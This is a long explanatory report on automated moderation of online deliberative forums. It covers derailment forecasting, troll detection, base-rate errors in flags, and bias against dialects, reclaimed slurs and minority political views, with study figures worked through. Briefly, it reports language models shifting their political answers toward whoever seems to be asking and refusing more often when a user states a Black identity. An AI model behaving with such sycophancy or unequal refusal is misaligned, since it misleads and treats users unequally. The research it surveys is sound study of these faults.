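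Forecasters may also do badly when operators move them to another forum. The labels from r/ChangeMyView reflect what its moderators consider hostile, and *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* describes adaptation to forums with little data of their own as heavily underexplored. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) addressed the problem on GitHub, where programmers discuss code. In its method, a language model summarises how the participants are interacting, then predicts from the summary whether the discussion will derail. The researchers had to adapt the summary instructions to the way arguments develop on GitHub. A citizens' panel on housing would presumably need its own instructions too, and a panel that meets only once will have no earlier conversations to learn from.

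### A participant's record

A participant's record seems the natural place to look for bad faith, because anyone can have a bad day. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* tested how much difference a bad day makes. Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) gave paid online workers either an easy quiz or one nearly impossible in the time allowed, and told them how they had done compared with a supposed average. The participants then commented on an article about the 2016 Democratic primaries, in a discussion that opened with either three troll comments or harmless ones.

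After the easy quiz and harmless comments, 35% of the participants' posts counted as trolling. The hard quiz alone raised this to 49%, the troll comments alone to 47%, and the two together to 68%. The experiment shows that being in a bad mood and seeing troll comments make ordinary people more likely to write comments that look like a troll's. It doesn't show that a bad mood makes people insincere, because the researchers defined trolling broadly, to include swearing and personal attacks.

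They found a similar pattern in more than 16 million posts on CNN's website. Users with no earlier flagged posts wrote a quarter of the posts that readers flagged for abuse. The researchers inferred a user's mood from whether readers had flagged the user's latest posts elsewhere. Mood and the state of the discussion together predicted trolling better than the user's longer history did.

Later work on Reddit suggests the same. Kumar and colleagues identified 929,000 accounts that had posted at least one extremely toxic comment between January 2020 and June 2021. Of these, 71% posted only a handful of toxic comments, while 4.3% were serial abusers. Together, the accounts wrote a third of all comments on Reddit, most of them harmless, so banning every account after one extreme comment would have prevented much harmless discussion.

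In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited users of seven subreddits whose comments had been removed for toxicity to chat with a bot, and 893 took part in the experiment. Many of those who chatted did so in good faith. In the conversations analysed closely, 21% of participants reflected to some degree on their own behaviour, and the same share of conversations included some hostility. Only 12% of the people invited had responded, and they may well have been the more reasonable ones. Even so, the chats did not measurably reduce toxic behaviour over the next month compared with a control group. This is one more reason to count only a change in behaviour as a repair.

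An account's record is still useful, and in some respects it is the best evidence a moderator has. Kumar and colleagues checked by hand comments flagged at a toxicity threshold of 0.8, and found that 72% were really toxic if the account had posted an extremely toxic comment before, but only 29% were if it hadn't. The record can also show repeated attacks, which a single comment can't. About 7% of the people who received a toxic reply were attacked repeatedly by the same account, often in several subreddits, and a moderator who sees one thread at a time would treat each attack as an isolated outburst.

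Relying on a participant's record is risky because it consists of earlier decisions, some of them wrong. If software mistakes someone's blunt style for abuse, their record will fill with flags, and each new flag will look more credible because of those before it. A moderator should count only violations that a person has confirmed, and let old ones expire.

More elaborate systems combine what an account writes with how it behaves. *Cross-National Information Attacks* identifies troll accounts by averaging the comment model's probabilities over everything a user has posted and adding ten facts about the account, including how often it repeats itself and whether it follows known trolls. Averaging helps because a single comment is unreliable evidence about an account. The system labelled an average of 22% of comments as trolling even among accounts it classed as ordinary.

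The researchers trained the system on 70 troll accounts that a Korean security institute had identified and 81 ordinary ones, and its F1 was 0.94. They then applied it to about 4 million users and flagged 23,998 of them, or 0.59%. They call these accounts suspected trolls because nobody has verified them independently. The test result is weaker evidence about these accounts than it seems. To find ordinary accounts, three researchers read 20 comments from each of 100 users and kept only the 81 on whom they all agreed, which removed the difficult cases. And 81 people are far too few to detect a small error rate. If the system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 200, about 20,000 of the 4 million users would be flagged by mistake, enough to account for most of the suspected trolls.

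The system also treated a low average number of likes as a sign of trolling. That may work for detecting foreign propaganda, but in a deliberative forum it would count against almost anyone who disagrees with the majority.

*X-Troll* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to detecting state-sponsored accounts. It reads an account's posts in order, gives more weight to the most informative ones, and outputs a label and the words that most influenced that label. A human moderator can at least check whether those words support the accusation. However, both systems learned from organised campaigns, and a lone participant who enjoys wasting other people's time may have little in common with a propaganda account.

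### Why a flag is not enough for a ban

Bad-faith participants are usually a small minority, so even a good detector's flags are less reliable than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a forum has 1,000 participants, of whom 20 (2%) act in bad faith. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 18 bad-faith participants and 49 of the 980 sincere ones, so only 27% of its 67 flags are correct.

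One remedy is to require a second flag. If the second check is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first check's, it again flags about 16 of the 18 trolls but only two or three of the 49 sincere people. About 87% of the people flagged twice would then be trolls.

But the errors in the two checks may well be related. Suppose the detector flagged many of the 49 because of how they write, for instance in a dialect it often misclassifies. They will write the same way next time. If the second check wrongly flags 60% of the 49, 29 sincere people end up with two flags, alongside the same 16 trolls.

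| Rule for flagging a person | Trolls flagged (of 20) | Sincere people flagged (of 980) | Share of flagged people who are trolls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One flag | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Two flags with independent errors | about 16 | 2 or 3 | about 87% |
| Two flags, with 60% of the wrongly flagged misread again | about 16 | about 29 | about 36% |

A forum that banned people automatically after one flag would lose almost three sincere participants for every troll it removed. A "two strikes" rule may not help much if the same model issues both strikes, since the result could be close to the bottom row. Running the comment through a different company's model may not help much either if both models learned from similar data.

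Operators can measure how much a second check adds by running it on comments that people have confirmed the first detector wrongly flagged, and counting how many it flags again. In this example, a result near 5% would mean that the second check adds a lot of evidence, while 60% would mean that it mostly repeats the first one's mistakes. The best second check is probably different in kind from the first, such as having a person read the whole thread, or clearly asking the participant to correct a breach and seeing what they do next.

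The figures in the example are invented, and the result changes with them. If trolls from elsewhere joined the forum until they made up 20% of participants, about 82% of the people the same detector flagged once would be trolls. An operator would have a better case for acting quickly during such a raid. At the original 2%, for 18 of every 19 flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only one of the 980 sincere participants, a false positive rate of about 0.1% instead of 5%.

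A false-positive rate of 5% is already better than the forecasting results. If one conversation in twenty turned hostile, the improved forecaster of Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil would raise about 34 correct alerts and 254 false ones per 1,000 conversations, so only about 12% of its alerts would be right. That may be tolerable when an alert only prompts a moderator to take a look, but it would be absurd to punish anyone on that basis.

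People who post a lot are also more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate comments, and its errors are independent, a sincere participant who posts 20 comments has an 18% chance of at least one wrong flag, compared with 1% for someone who posts once. A rule that counts flags without considering how much a person has written would therefore penalize people for posting often.

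Given these numbers, a forum shouldn't ban people automatically when software flags them as acting in bad faith. It can still use the flags to decide which threads a human moderator reads first. It can also automate narrower decisions that are easy to check and undo, such as holding the tenth identical copy of a comment for a moderator to review.

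## Errors against dialects, identities and reclaimed words

A false positive rate is an average over everyone in a forum, so it can look low while a few people suffer most of the errors. Suppose a system wrongly flags 3% of legitimate comments from most participants, but 9% from the one in ten who write in a dialect it misreads. If everyone posts equally often, the overall rate is 3.6%, and an operator who checks only that figure won't see that the dialect's writers are wrongly flagged three times as often as everyone else.

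The gap between the groups widens as flags accumulate. The table shows the effect on someone who posts 20 legitimate comments, assuming the errors are independent.

| Over 20 legitimate comments | At a 3% false positive rate | At a 9% false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average number of wrong flags | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Chance of at least one wrong flag | 46% | 85% |
| Chance of at least three wrong flags | 2% | 27% |

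The last row matters because some communities, such as r/ChangeMyView, temporarily ban people after a third removal. If a forum applied such a rule to this system's flags, an error rate three times as high would make a wrongful ban about thirteen times as likely. In practice the errors wouldn't be independent, because someone who writes every comment in the dialect would collect more flags than someone who uses it now and then.

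The rates in this example are invented, but researchers have measured wider gaps.

### Labels that penalised a dialect

The best-documented case is African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by paid workers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. The more a tweet looked like African American English, the more likely the workers were to label it offensive or abusive (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35).

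Classifiers trained on these labels showed the same pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. The other classifier wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% of non-abusive tweets as abusive, respectively. Yet the first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because the workers had labelled most of those tweets offensive and its output matched those labels. An operator who compared only accuracy would have concluded that it worked better for Black users.

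In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data. All five classifiers tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

Some of the bias came from workers lacking context. When Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. Perspective API's scores for anti-Black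 language were closer to these people's ratings than to those of people who scored lower.

Recent tests suggest that a language model with a policy prompt doesn't entirely avoid the problem, even though it doesn't need a collection of labelled tweets. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models on tweets in African American English and the same tweets translated into standard English. Depending on the model, the two versions got different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, although imperfect translation may explain some of this. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best-performing emotion detectors it tested falsely detected anger and disgust more often in African American English. Two of them, GPT-4o-mini and a related model, missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often as in general American English. Neither study tested moderation,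 but an AI moderator told to look for hostility has to make much the same judgement.

The size of the penalty also depends on the dialect and the system. *Not Safe for All* (2026) used five English dialects to audit filters that screen requests to image generators. One filter blocked harmless requests in Chicano English about 28 percentage points more often than the same requests in standard American English, while Indian English showed almost no gap. An operator therefore can't assume that a system is fair to one dialect because it is fair to another. Adding a comparable number of typing errors to standard English did not reproduce the penalty, which suggests that the filters weren't simply reacting to unfamiliar spelling.

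### Words read without their speaker

A reclaimed slur, such as "queer," is an insult that members of the group it targets have adopted as a sign of pride or friendship. HateCheck, a public test suite for hate-speech detectors, pairs "We fought hard for queer rights" with "That's only natural for a queer like you." A reader can tell the reclaimed use from the insult without knowing anything about the speaker.

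Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, report that the four systems tested in the original 2021 HateCheck study classified most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful. The same systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. The likely reason is that their training data contained many sentences like "That's a great fucking idea" and few in which people used a slur among friends.

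The names of groups can also trigger false positives. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged too much content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and too many replies that challenged hate speech. They also missed hatred expressed indirectly. The services that dated their models gave 2023, so these results partly describe older software. In a debate about policing or asylum, a system with these faults could leave up a politely worded slight and remove the target's reply.

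Posts about racism have the same problem. *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (Lee, Gligoric and colleagues, 2024) studied real posts from a neighbourhood social network. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including then-recent language models, disproportionately flagged accounts of experiencing racism as toxic, and so did human users. In a follow-up experiment, seeing such a post suppressed gave Black Americans a worse view of the community and of their own place in it, so one wrongful removal can discourage several people from speaking.

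### Rules that leave out in-group use

A moderator can also silence people by following a badly drafted rule, the crudest being a list of banned words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such lists suppress harmless mentions of identities and body parts, as well as non-pornographic writing by queer people and sex educators. Facebook used to ban posts containing the Arabic word *shahid*, usually translated as "martyr". In July 2024 the company reported that it had lifted the ban except where a post broke another rule.

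Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Ten Arab annotators judged each post. About 60% of them saw no breach of Facebook's rules, and 71% saw no reason to remove the posts. The results suggest that a company and the people it moderates can read the same rules very differently. They don't measure how often Facebook was wrong, because users volunteered the posts and presumably included the removals they most resented.

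Language models made for moderation come with rules that their developers may have written for another purpose. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* looked at sentences that older filters had passed but the moderation model Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe. The model classed 22.8% of them as "politically sensitive topics". That category may suit a company that wants its customer-service chatbot to stay out of politics, but a forum on public policy would have to switch it off.

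### The audit of reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether language models can tell reclaimed slurs from hateful ones. They used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs, one racist (the n-word), one homophobic (the f-word) and one sexist (the b-word). About half the posts came from Twitter. Almost all the others came from DynaHate, a collection that people wrote to expose weaknesses in hate-speech detectors, so the posts were probably harder to classify than those in an ordinary forum. At least five members of the community concerned had labelled each post, and the majority label was treated as correct. By that standard, 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense.

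Chance and Chang compared four general language models and four made for moderation, with Perspective API as a baseline. The general models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat. The moderation models were OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI. Systems that could write text had to label each use as reclaimed or derogatory and give a reason. For the rest, the researchers counted a flag as a label of derogatory.

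They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two sets of labels would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model agreed with the community on 60% of posts, and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa would be 0.10 / 0.50, or 0.2. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything below 0 is worse than chance.

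Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. The systems did best on the b-word. On the n-word, every system except Llama 3.1 scored below zero, and Llama 3.1 reached only 0.04. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right on 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that accuracy, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. Systems built for moderation did not consistently outperform the others.

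WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. Its developers built it mainly to catch harmful requests to chatbots, so these results are little evidence of how well it does that job, but a forum that used it as a comment filter would block every such reclaimed use. Llama Guard 3 has a suitable rule but often failed to apply it. Its definition of hate covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, which a reclaimed use does not do, yet it flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates.

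However, the models' errors don't fully explain the low agreement. The posts and labels came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), whose annotators often disagreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several people that also runs from 0 at chance level to 1, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The models also did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. Because the right answers for the n-word were so uncertain, the models' negative scores on it are only weak evidence that they misread it more than the other slurs. WildGuard's result doesn't depend on the labels in this way, because a system that flags nearly everything can't distinguish the two uses, whatever the right answers are.

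### What happened when the researchers added definitions

An operator might naturally try explaining reclaimed slurs in the policy prompt. Chance and Chang tried this with the systems whose instructions they could change, which excluded WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. For the systems that write text, the new prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory uses and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community. Agreement with the community's labels improved for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but worsened for Llama 3.1 and WildChat.

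Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more consistently than their decisions. Without definitions, the explanations cited details such as emoji, hashtags, affectionate phrasing or the relationship between the people involved. With definitions, the explanations for all three slurs used the prompt's own words, "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride", whether the models classified a post as reclaimed or derogatory. An explanation that repeats the rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule determined the decision. A reason is easier to check if it refers to something in the comment, such as whom an insult addresses.

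ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a text breaks a policy, so the researchers added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. But the estimated probability of a violation fell for hateful posts too, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed uses. For the n-word, the two falls were almost equal (0.13 and 0.15). The model had become more lenient toward both kinds of post, which improved its score because most of the posts were reclaimed uses. The same change would make moderation worse in a forum where most slurs are attacks.

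GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024, and the much stronger models now available may well read these posts better. The study by Sabadin and colleagues offers some evidence on newer systems. It tested five open systems in eleven languages, including two current multilingual moderation models. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did not separate harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones as well as an individual native speaker did.

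More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, widening the gap between the best- and worst-served languages. Two of the three authors work for an online-safety company, which has an interest in finding faults in existing tools. The result is still a good reason not to assume a newer model has solved the problem in every language its users write.

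### Measuring errors group by group

Operators can find many of these problems before launch by comparing error rates between groups. They need enough comments that people have confirmed as legitimate, because a difference in the number of flags alone might reflect a difference in behaviour. With 50 such comments from each group, false positive rates of 3% and 9% would produce about one or two wrong flags in one group and four or five in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 300 from each, the expected numbers are 9 and 27, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

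The same test should also use abusive comments in each dialect and language, including abuse without any obvious insult, to measure how much the system misses. A system that can't read a language may flag nothing in it, in which case its false positive rate is zero and the language's speakers have no protection from abuse. Sabadin and colleagues warn that if testers report only false positives, the language a system reads worst can look the most fairly treated.

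### Which remedies help

Retraining reduced the dialect penalty in older classifiers. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from relying on signs of African American English, which substantially reduced false positives for the dialect with little effect on overall performance. But most forum operators rent or download a model and have neither the data nor the staff to retrain it, so they have to work mainly with labels for testing, information about speakers, thresholds and human reviewers.

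**Community annotators.** Members of an affected community can recognise uses that outsiders misread, and a forum that tests its moderator without them may never notice these errors. But a handful of annotators can't represent a whole community. The 21 people who completed the reclaimed-slur task were recruited through networks for Black, queer and women researchers in AI, and even they agreed very little with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues conclude that community membership alone can't supply a reliable standard. An operator can account for this disagreement by automating removal only for the kinds of comment that nearly all the annotators would remove, rather than relying on a majority vote.

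**Speaker context.** Telling the moderator about the speaker could help it interpret words whose meaning depends on who says them, but it poses a serious risk to privacy. The forum would have to collect people's race or sexuality, or guess it from their writing, and a leak could expose someone who had joined a discussion anonymously. Trolls could also lie about who they are.

Information about an author's identity might not even help. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open-weight chatbots the same tasks with different signals of the user's identity. Saying "I'm Black" made the chatbots refuse more often, while instructions written in African American English almost eliminated refusals. Refusing a request differs from removing a comment, but the experiment shows that a model can treat a statement of identity as a warning sign. Human labellers can react similarly.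 *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) cautions that telling labellers an author's dialect or race sometimes feeds their prejudices.

Much of the useful context is already in the thread. The annotators' decisions about whether to report a post depended partly on whether the slur was derogatory and whether it targeted the post's author. An AI moderator can check whom a word addresses and how that person responded without knowing anyone's race. This won't settle every case, because strangers can attack each other with a word that friends use affectionately, and a new participant has no history with anyone. But it requires no new personal data, and it fits a rule against attacking other participants better than a list of banned words does.

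**Separate thresholds.** A forum could require a higher toxicity score before it acts on comments in a dialect that its system over-flags. A single threshold can't remove the gap between dialects if the scores are skewed. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested an older model, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity scores were 0.28 and 0.15, respectively, and the model flagged more of the African American English tweets at every threshold between the extremes. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless, so the figures are only a rough measure of error.

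Separate thresholds are most practical for languages, which software can usually identify from the comment. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), an entry in a competition to detect reclaimed slurs, used different thresholds for English, Spanish and Italian tweets. Dialects are harder to identify because people mix them with standard English. A higher threshold for a dialect wrongly flags fewer comments but lets through more abuse written in it, much of which may target its own speakers. Unless the underlying scores improve, changing the threshold reduces one error against those speakers by increasing the other.

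**Human review.** Chance and Chang recommend automating decisions only where the meaning doesn't depend on the speaker's identity, and sending the rest to people. This is the best available remedy for errors involving reclaimed slurs and accounts of racism. Human reviewers need help too, because ordinary users in the study of the neighbourhood network made the same kind of error as the algorithms. Lee and colleagues found that reframing the guidelines reduced this error among people across the political spectrum. A forum should tell its reviewers explicitly that describing racism, quoting an insult one has received and using a reclaimed word about oneself are allowed.

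Reviewers also need time. If the software hides every uncertain comment in a live discussion until someone has read it, people who write in a dialect the software misreads will keep joining the conversation late, even if the reviewer approves everything they say. It is better to leave uncertain comments visible during the review and hide in advance only those that clearly threaten or attack another participant.

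## Errors against unpopular opinions

A moderator can sanction someone for the opinion in a comment even when the comment is in standard English and contains no slur. A moderator shows viewpoint bias if it is more likely to sanction people who hold one view than people who hold another but behave the same way. This bias is hard to measure because people with different views may also behave differently. If a forum's moderators remove more comments by conservatives than by liberals, the moderators may be biased, or the conservatives may break the rules more often.

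### A debate group for knitters

Shen, Yoder and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums* (2018). They examined Big Issues Debate, a political discussion group on Ravelry, a social network for knitters and other textile hobbyists. The data covered 350,376 posts by 3,320 users between 2007 and 2017. Most members were liberal, and some conservatives complained that the moderators were biased against them. Moderators could not join debates they moderated. They ruled on posts that other users had flagged and usually crossed out the offending words.

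The researchers measured both opinion and conduct. Readers could tag a post "agree" or "disagree". If a user's posts in a thread drew more "disagree" than "agree" tags, the researchers classed the user as holding the minority view there. They classed anyone who held the minority view in most of their threads as a minority-view user. For conduct, software sorted sentences into ten kinds of speech act, such as making a claim or reporting an experience. Three kinds stood out in sanctioned posts: personal opinions, including harsh judgements of others; exclamations such as "le sigh"; and questioning or dismissing what someone else had said. The researchers gave each post a risk score based on whichever of the three was strongest. They also counted how many of the user's posts moderators had sanctioned in the previous 30 days.

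They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability *p* that moderators sanction a post:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ minority + b₂ risk + b₃ past + b₄ (risk × past) + b₅ (risk × minority) + b₆ (past × minority)

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. "Minority" is 1 for minority-view users and 0 for everyone else. Risk and past sanctions are in standard deviations, a measure of how much posts typically vary. The last three terms let the effect of one factor depend on another. Each coefficient b gives an odds ratio, e^b, which is the number that multiplies the odds when that term rises by one. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

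| Term | Odds ratio | Statistically significant |
|---|---:|---|
| Minority viewpoint | 5.685 | Yes |
| High-risk behaviour | 1.649 | Yes |
| Past sanctions | 1.328 | Yes |
| Risk × past sanctions | 1.000 | No |
| Risk × minority viewpoint | 0.915 | No |
| Past sanctions × minority viewpoint | 0.827 | Yes |

Users with minority views were more likely to be sanctioned than users with majority views, even when their posts had the same risk score. Shen and colleagues call this bias small because the gap was only 0.13 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

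Although the odds ratio was above 5, sanctions were rare, so the absolute difference was small. Suppose moderators sanction 0.5% of a certain kind of post when majority-view users write it. Multiplying the odds by 5.685 raises the figure for minority-view users to about 2.8%. Nearly all posts from both groups survive, so the bias has little effect on the discussion as a whole. But a minority-view user who writes 100 such posts can expect nearly three sanctions, compared with 0.5 for a majority-view user. Minority-view users in the group also wrote more posts each, perhaps because they had fewer allies to help defend their views.

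An increase of one standard deviation in past sanctions raised a majority-view user's odds by 33%, but a minority-view user's by only about 10% (1.328 × 0.827 ≈ 1.10). Shen and colleagues suggest that minority-view users may have avoided risky behaviour after a sanction. That would be welcome if they stopped insulting people, but not if they stopped questioning the majority's claims, which also counted as risky.

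The regression can't show that the moderators were prejudiced. They saw what users flagged, and many more users were likely to flag a conservative's rude post than a liberal's. Even if the moderators ruled fairly on every flag, they would still have sanctioned conservatives disproportionately. The measure of conduct is also crude. Minority-view users may have been rude in ways the risk score missed, which would make the regression overstate the bias. On the other hand, the researchers chose the risky speech acts by looking at what moderators had sanctioned, so the score may reflect some of the moderators' bias, which would make the regression understate it.

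Users' complaints fit the flagging explanation fairly well. Most sanctioned users accepted that they had broken a rule, but objected that others had done the same without being sanctioned. An operator who reviews only the sanctions would miss this problem, because the evidence is in the majority's unsanctioned posts.

Other studies of people acting as moderators also found bias. In an interview with Godfrey (2024), *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, Justin Huang discussed a study of more than a hundred Reddit communities that he conducted with two colleagues. Moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics, and the bias was not limited to one side. Nautilus' *The anonymous culture cops of the internet* describes an experiment in which people who strongly identified with a political cause removed almost 30% of the comments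 that conflicted with their views and about 16% of those they found more agreeable. Less committed participants removed about 20% of both. If that holds outside the experiment, forums should be wary of recruiting their most passionate members as moderators.

### Language models with a political persona

A language model can also favour one political side if its instructions give it that side's outlook. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, gave models personas, short descriptions of a person whose outlook the model should adopt. They had each model answer a 62-question political test under 200,000 invented personas and kept the personas with the most extreme results. The models then judged 688 Reddit statements that attacked political groups and that human annotators had labelled hateful. The table shows how many of these attacks each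 model also called hateful. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Target of the attack | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Left-wingers | 48.4% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Right-wingers | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
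| Llama 3.1 70B | Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

The smallest model flagged more attacks, regardless of the target, when it was given a left-wing persona. The two larger models judged attacks on one political side more harshly when given a persona from that side than when given one from the opposite side. The same happened with attacks on Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives.

On a general collection of hate speech, the personas barely changed accuracy. The largest model scored 78.0% without a persona and averaged 78.3% with one, so an operator who tested only accuracy would have missed the bias.

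Few operators would tell their moderator to act like a partisan, and these personas were extreme. But an instruction to judge comments "as a typical member of this community would" might have a similar effect in a forum where most members share a political outlook. Every statement in the study was hateful, so its findings are about missed abuse. They don't show that the models would remove a civil comment for its politics.

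### Default models in 2026

Most operators will use a model without a persona, and such models lean left on political questionnaires. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) confirmed this for six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also found that the models shifted their answers towards the views of whoever seemed to be asking. The shift was eight times as large when the asker appeared to be a conservative Republican as when the asker appeared to be a progressive Democrat.

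A model's political lean on a questionnaire may not carry over to its decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked models to answer a questionnaire and vote on Swiss referendums. Their answers were closest to the positions of left-wing parties, but their votes were closest to those of centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. In a consultation about a reform, a bias like this could favour people who want to keep things as they are, whether they are on the left or the right.

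Two other tests come closer to moderation. In *Polarization by Default* (2026), models chose which posts to show people. On X they picked too many left-leaning posts, even though right-leaning posts were the largest group in the pool. Leaving political instructions out of the prompt did not remove the bias. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave seven open-weight models 5,600 pairs of prompts about international conflicts. The prompts in each pair described legally equivalent actions with the countries swapped. Every model treated countries in tension or at war less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones, partly because it refused a request or rejected its premise for one country but not the other.

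These tests make it unsafe to assume that a default model is neutral, but none of them asked a model whether to remove a comment. A comparison of seven systems did, though it concerned hatred of demographic groups, not political opinions. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* reports that some systems flagged content that others accepted. PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals* reports that several of the language models also needed stronger evidence of hate for some groups than for others. Operators will have to test how default models treat opposing opinions in their own forums.

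### Unequal sanctions under neutral rules

Anyone checking an AI moderator for political bias first needs to decide what would count as bias. *Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation* uses two formal criteria. Independence requires the same rate of sanctions for people of every political leaning, while separation requires equal rates across leanings only among people who behaved alike.

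Suppose two political groups have 1,000 members each, and 20 people in the first and 80 in the second break a rule. A moderator who catches three quarters of the offenders in each group and makes no false accusations will sanction 15 people in the first group and 60 in the second. This violates independence, which requires equal sanction rates across the groups, but satisfies separation, which requires equal rates among offenders and equal rates among non-offenders. A moderator who sanctioned 15 offenders from each group would satisfy independence but let 65 of the second group's 80 offenders go. Separation is the right test because viewpoint bias means treating the same conduct differently depending on a person's views.

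*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) followed 9,000 Twitter users who were politically active during the 2020 US election. Half had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half one supporting Joe Biden. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) reports that the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. A politically neutral policy against misinformation would therefore have led to more suspensions in that group.

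Critics object that "low-quality" may just mean "disliked by liberal fact-checkers". The researchers had anticipated this and still found the difference when they used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* points out that the difference remained even with ratings from Republicans alone.

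Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes instead of expert ratings. In this programme, X's users write corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. X treats a correction as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Republicans had written 60% of the posts for which users proposed a correction, and 70% of those whose correction was rated helpful. If the gap came from Democrats unfairly targeting Republican posts, requiring agreement between people who usually disagree should have narrowed it. The gap also wasn't due to Republicans posting more, since a random sample of posts contained more from Democrats.

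This is good evidence that the groups behaved differently, but Twitter may also have been biased, as Mosleh and colleagues accept. Nobody outside the company knows why it suspended each account. The pattern may also differ in other periods. Reason suggests that after the 2016 election, Democrats were the ones sharing dubious explanations for their defeat.

A rule can also favour one side even if moderators apply it evenly. For example, choosing to sanction false claims but not personal insults affects who is sanctioned. In a deliberative forum, where participants can correct each other, sharing a bad source is weak grounds for a sanction. The operator should therefore ask whether each rule is necessary before asking whether it is enforced fairly.

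Neutral enforcement may discourage a minority in another way. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, built a mathematical model of a platform with a larger and a smaller political group. A reader's satisfaction with a post is

U = αH + (1 − α)V + ε

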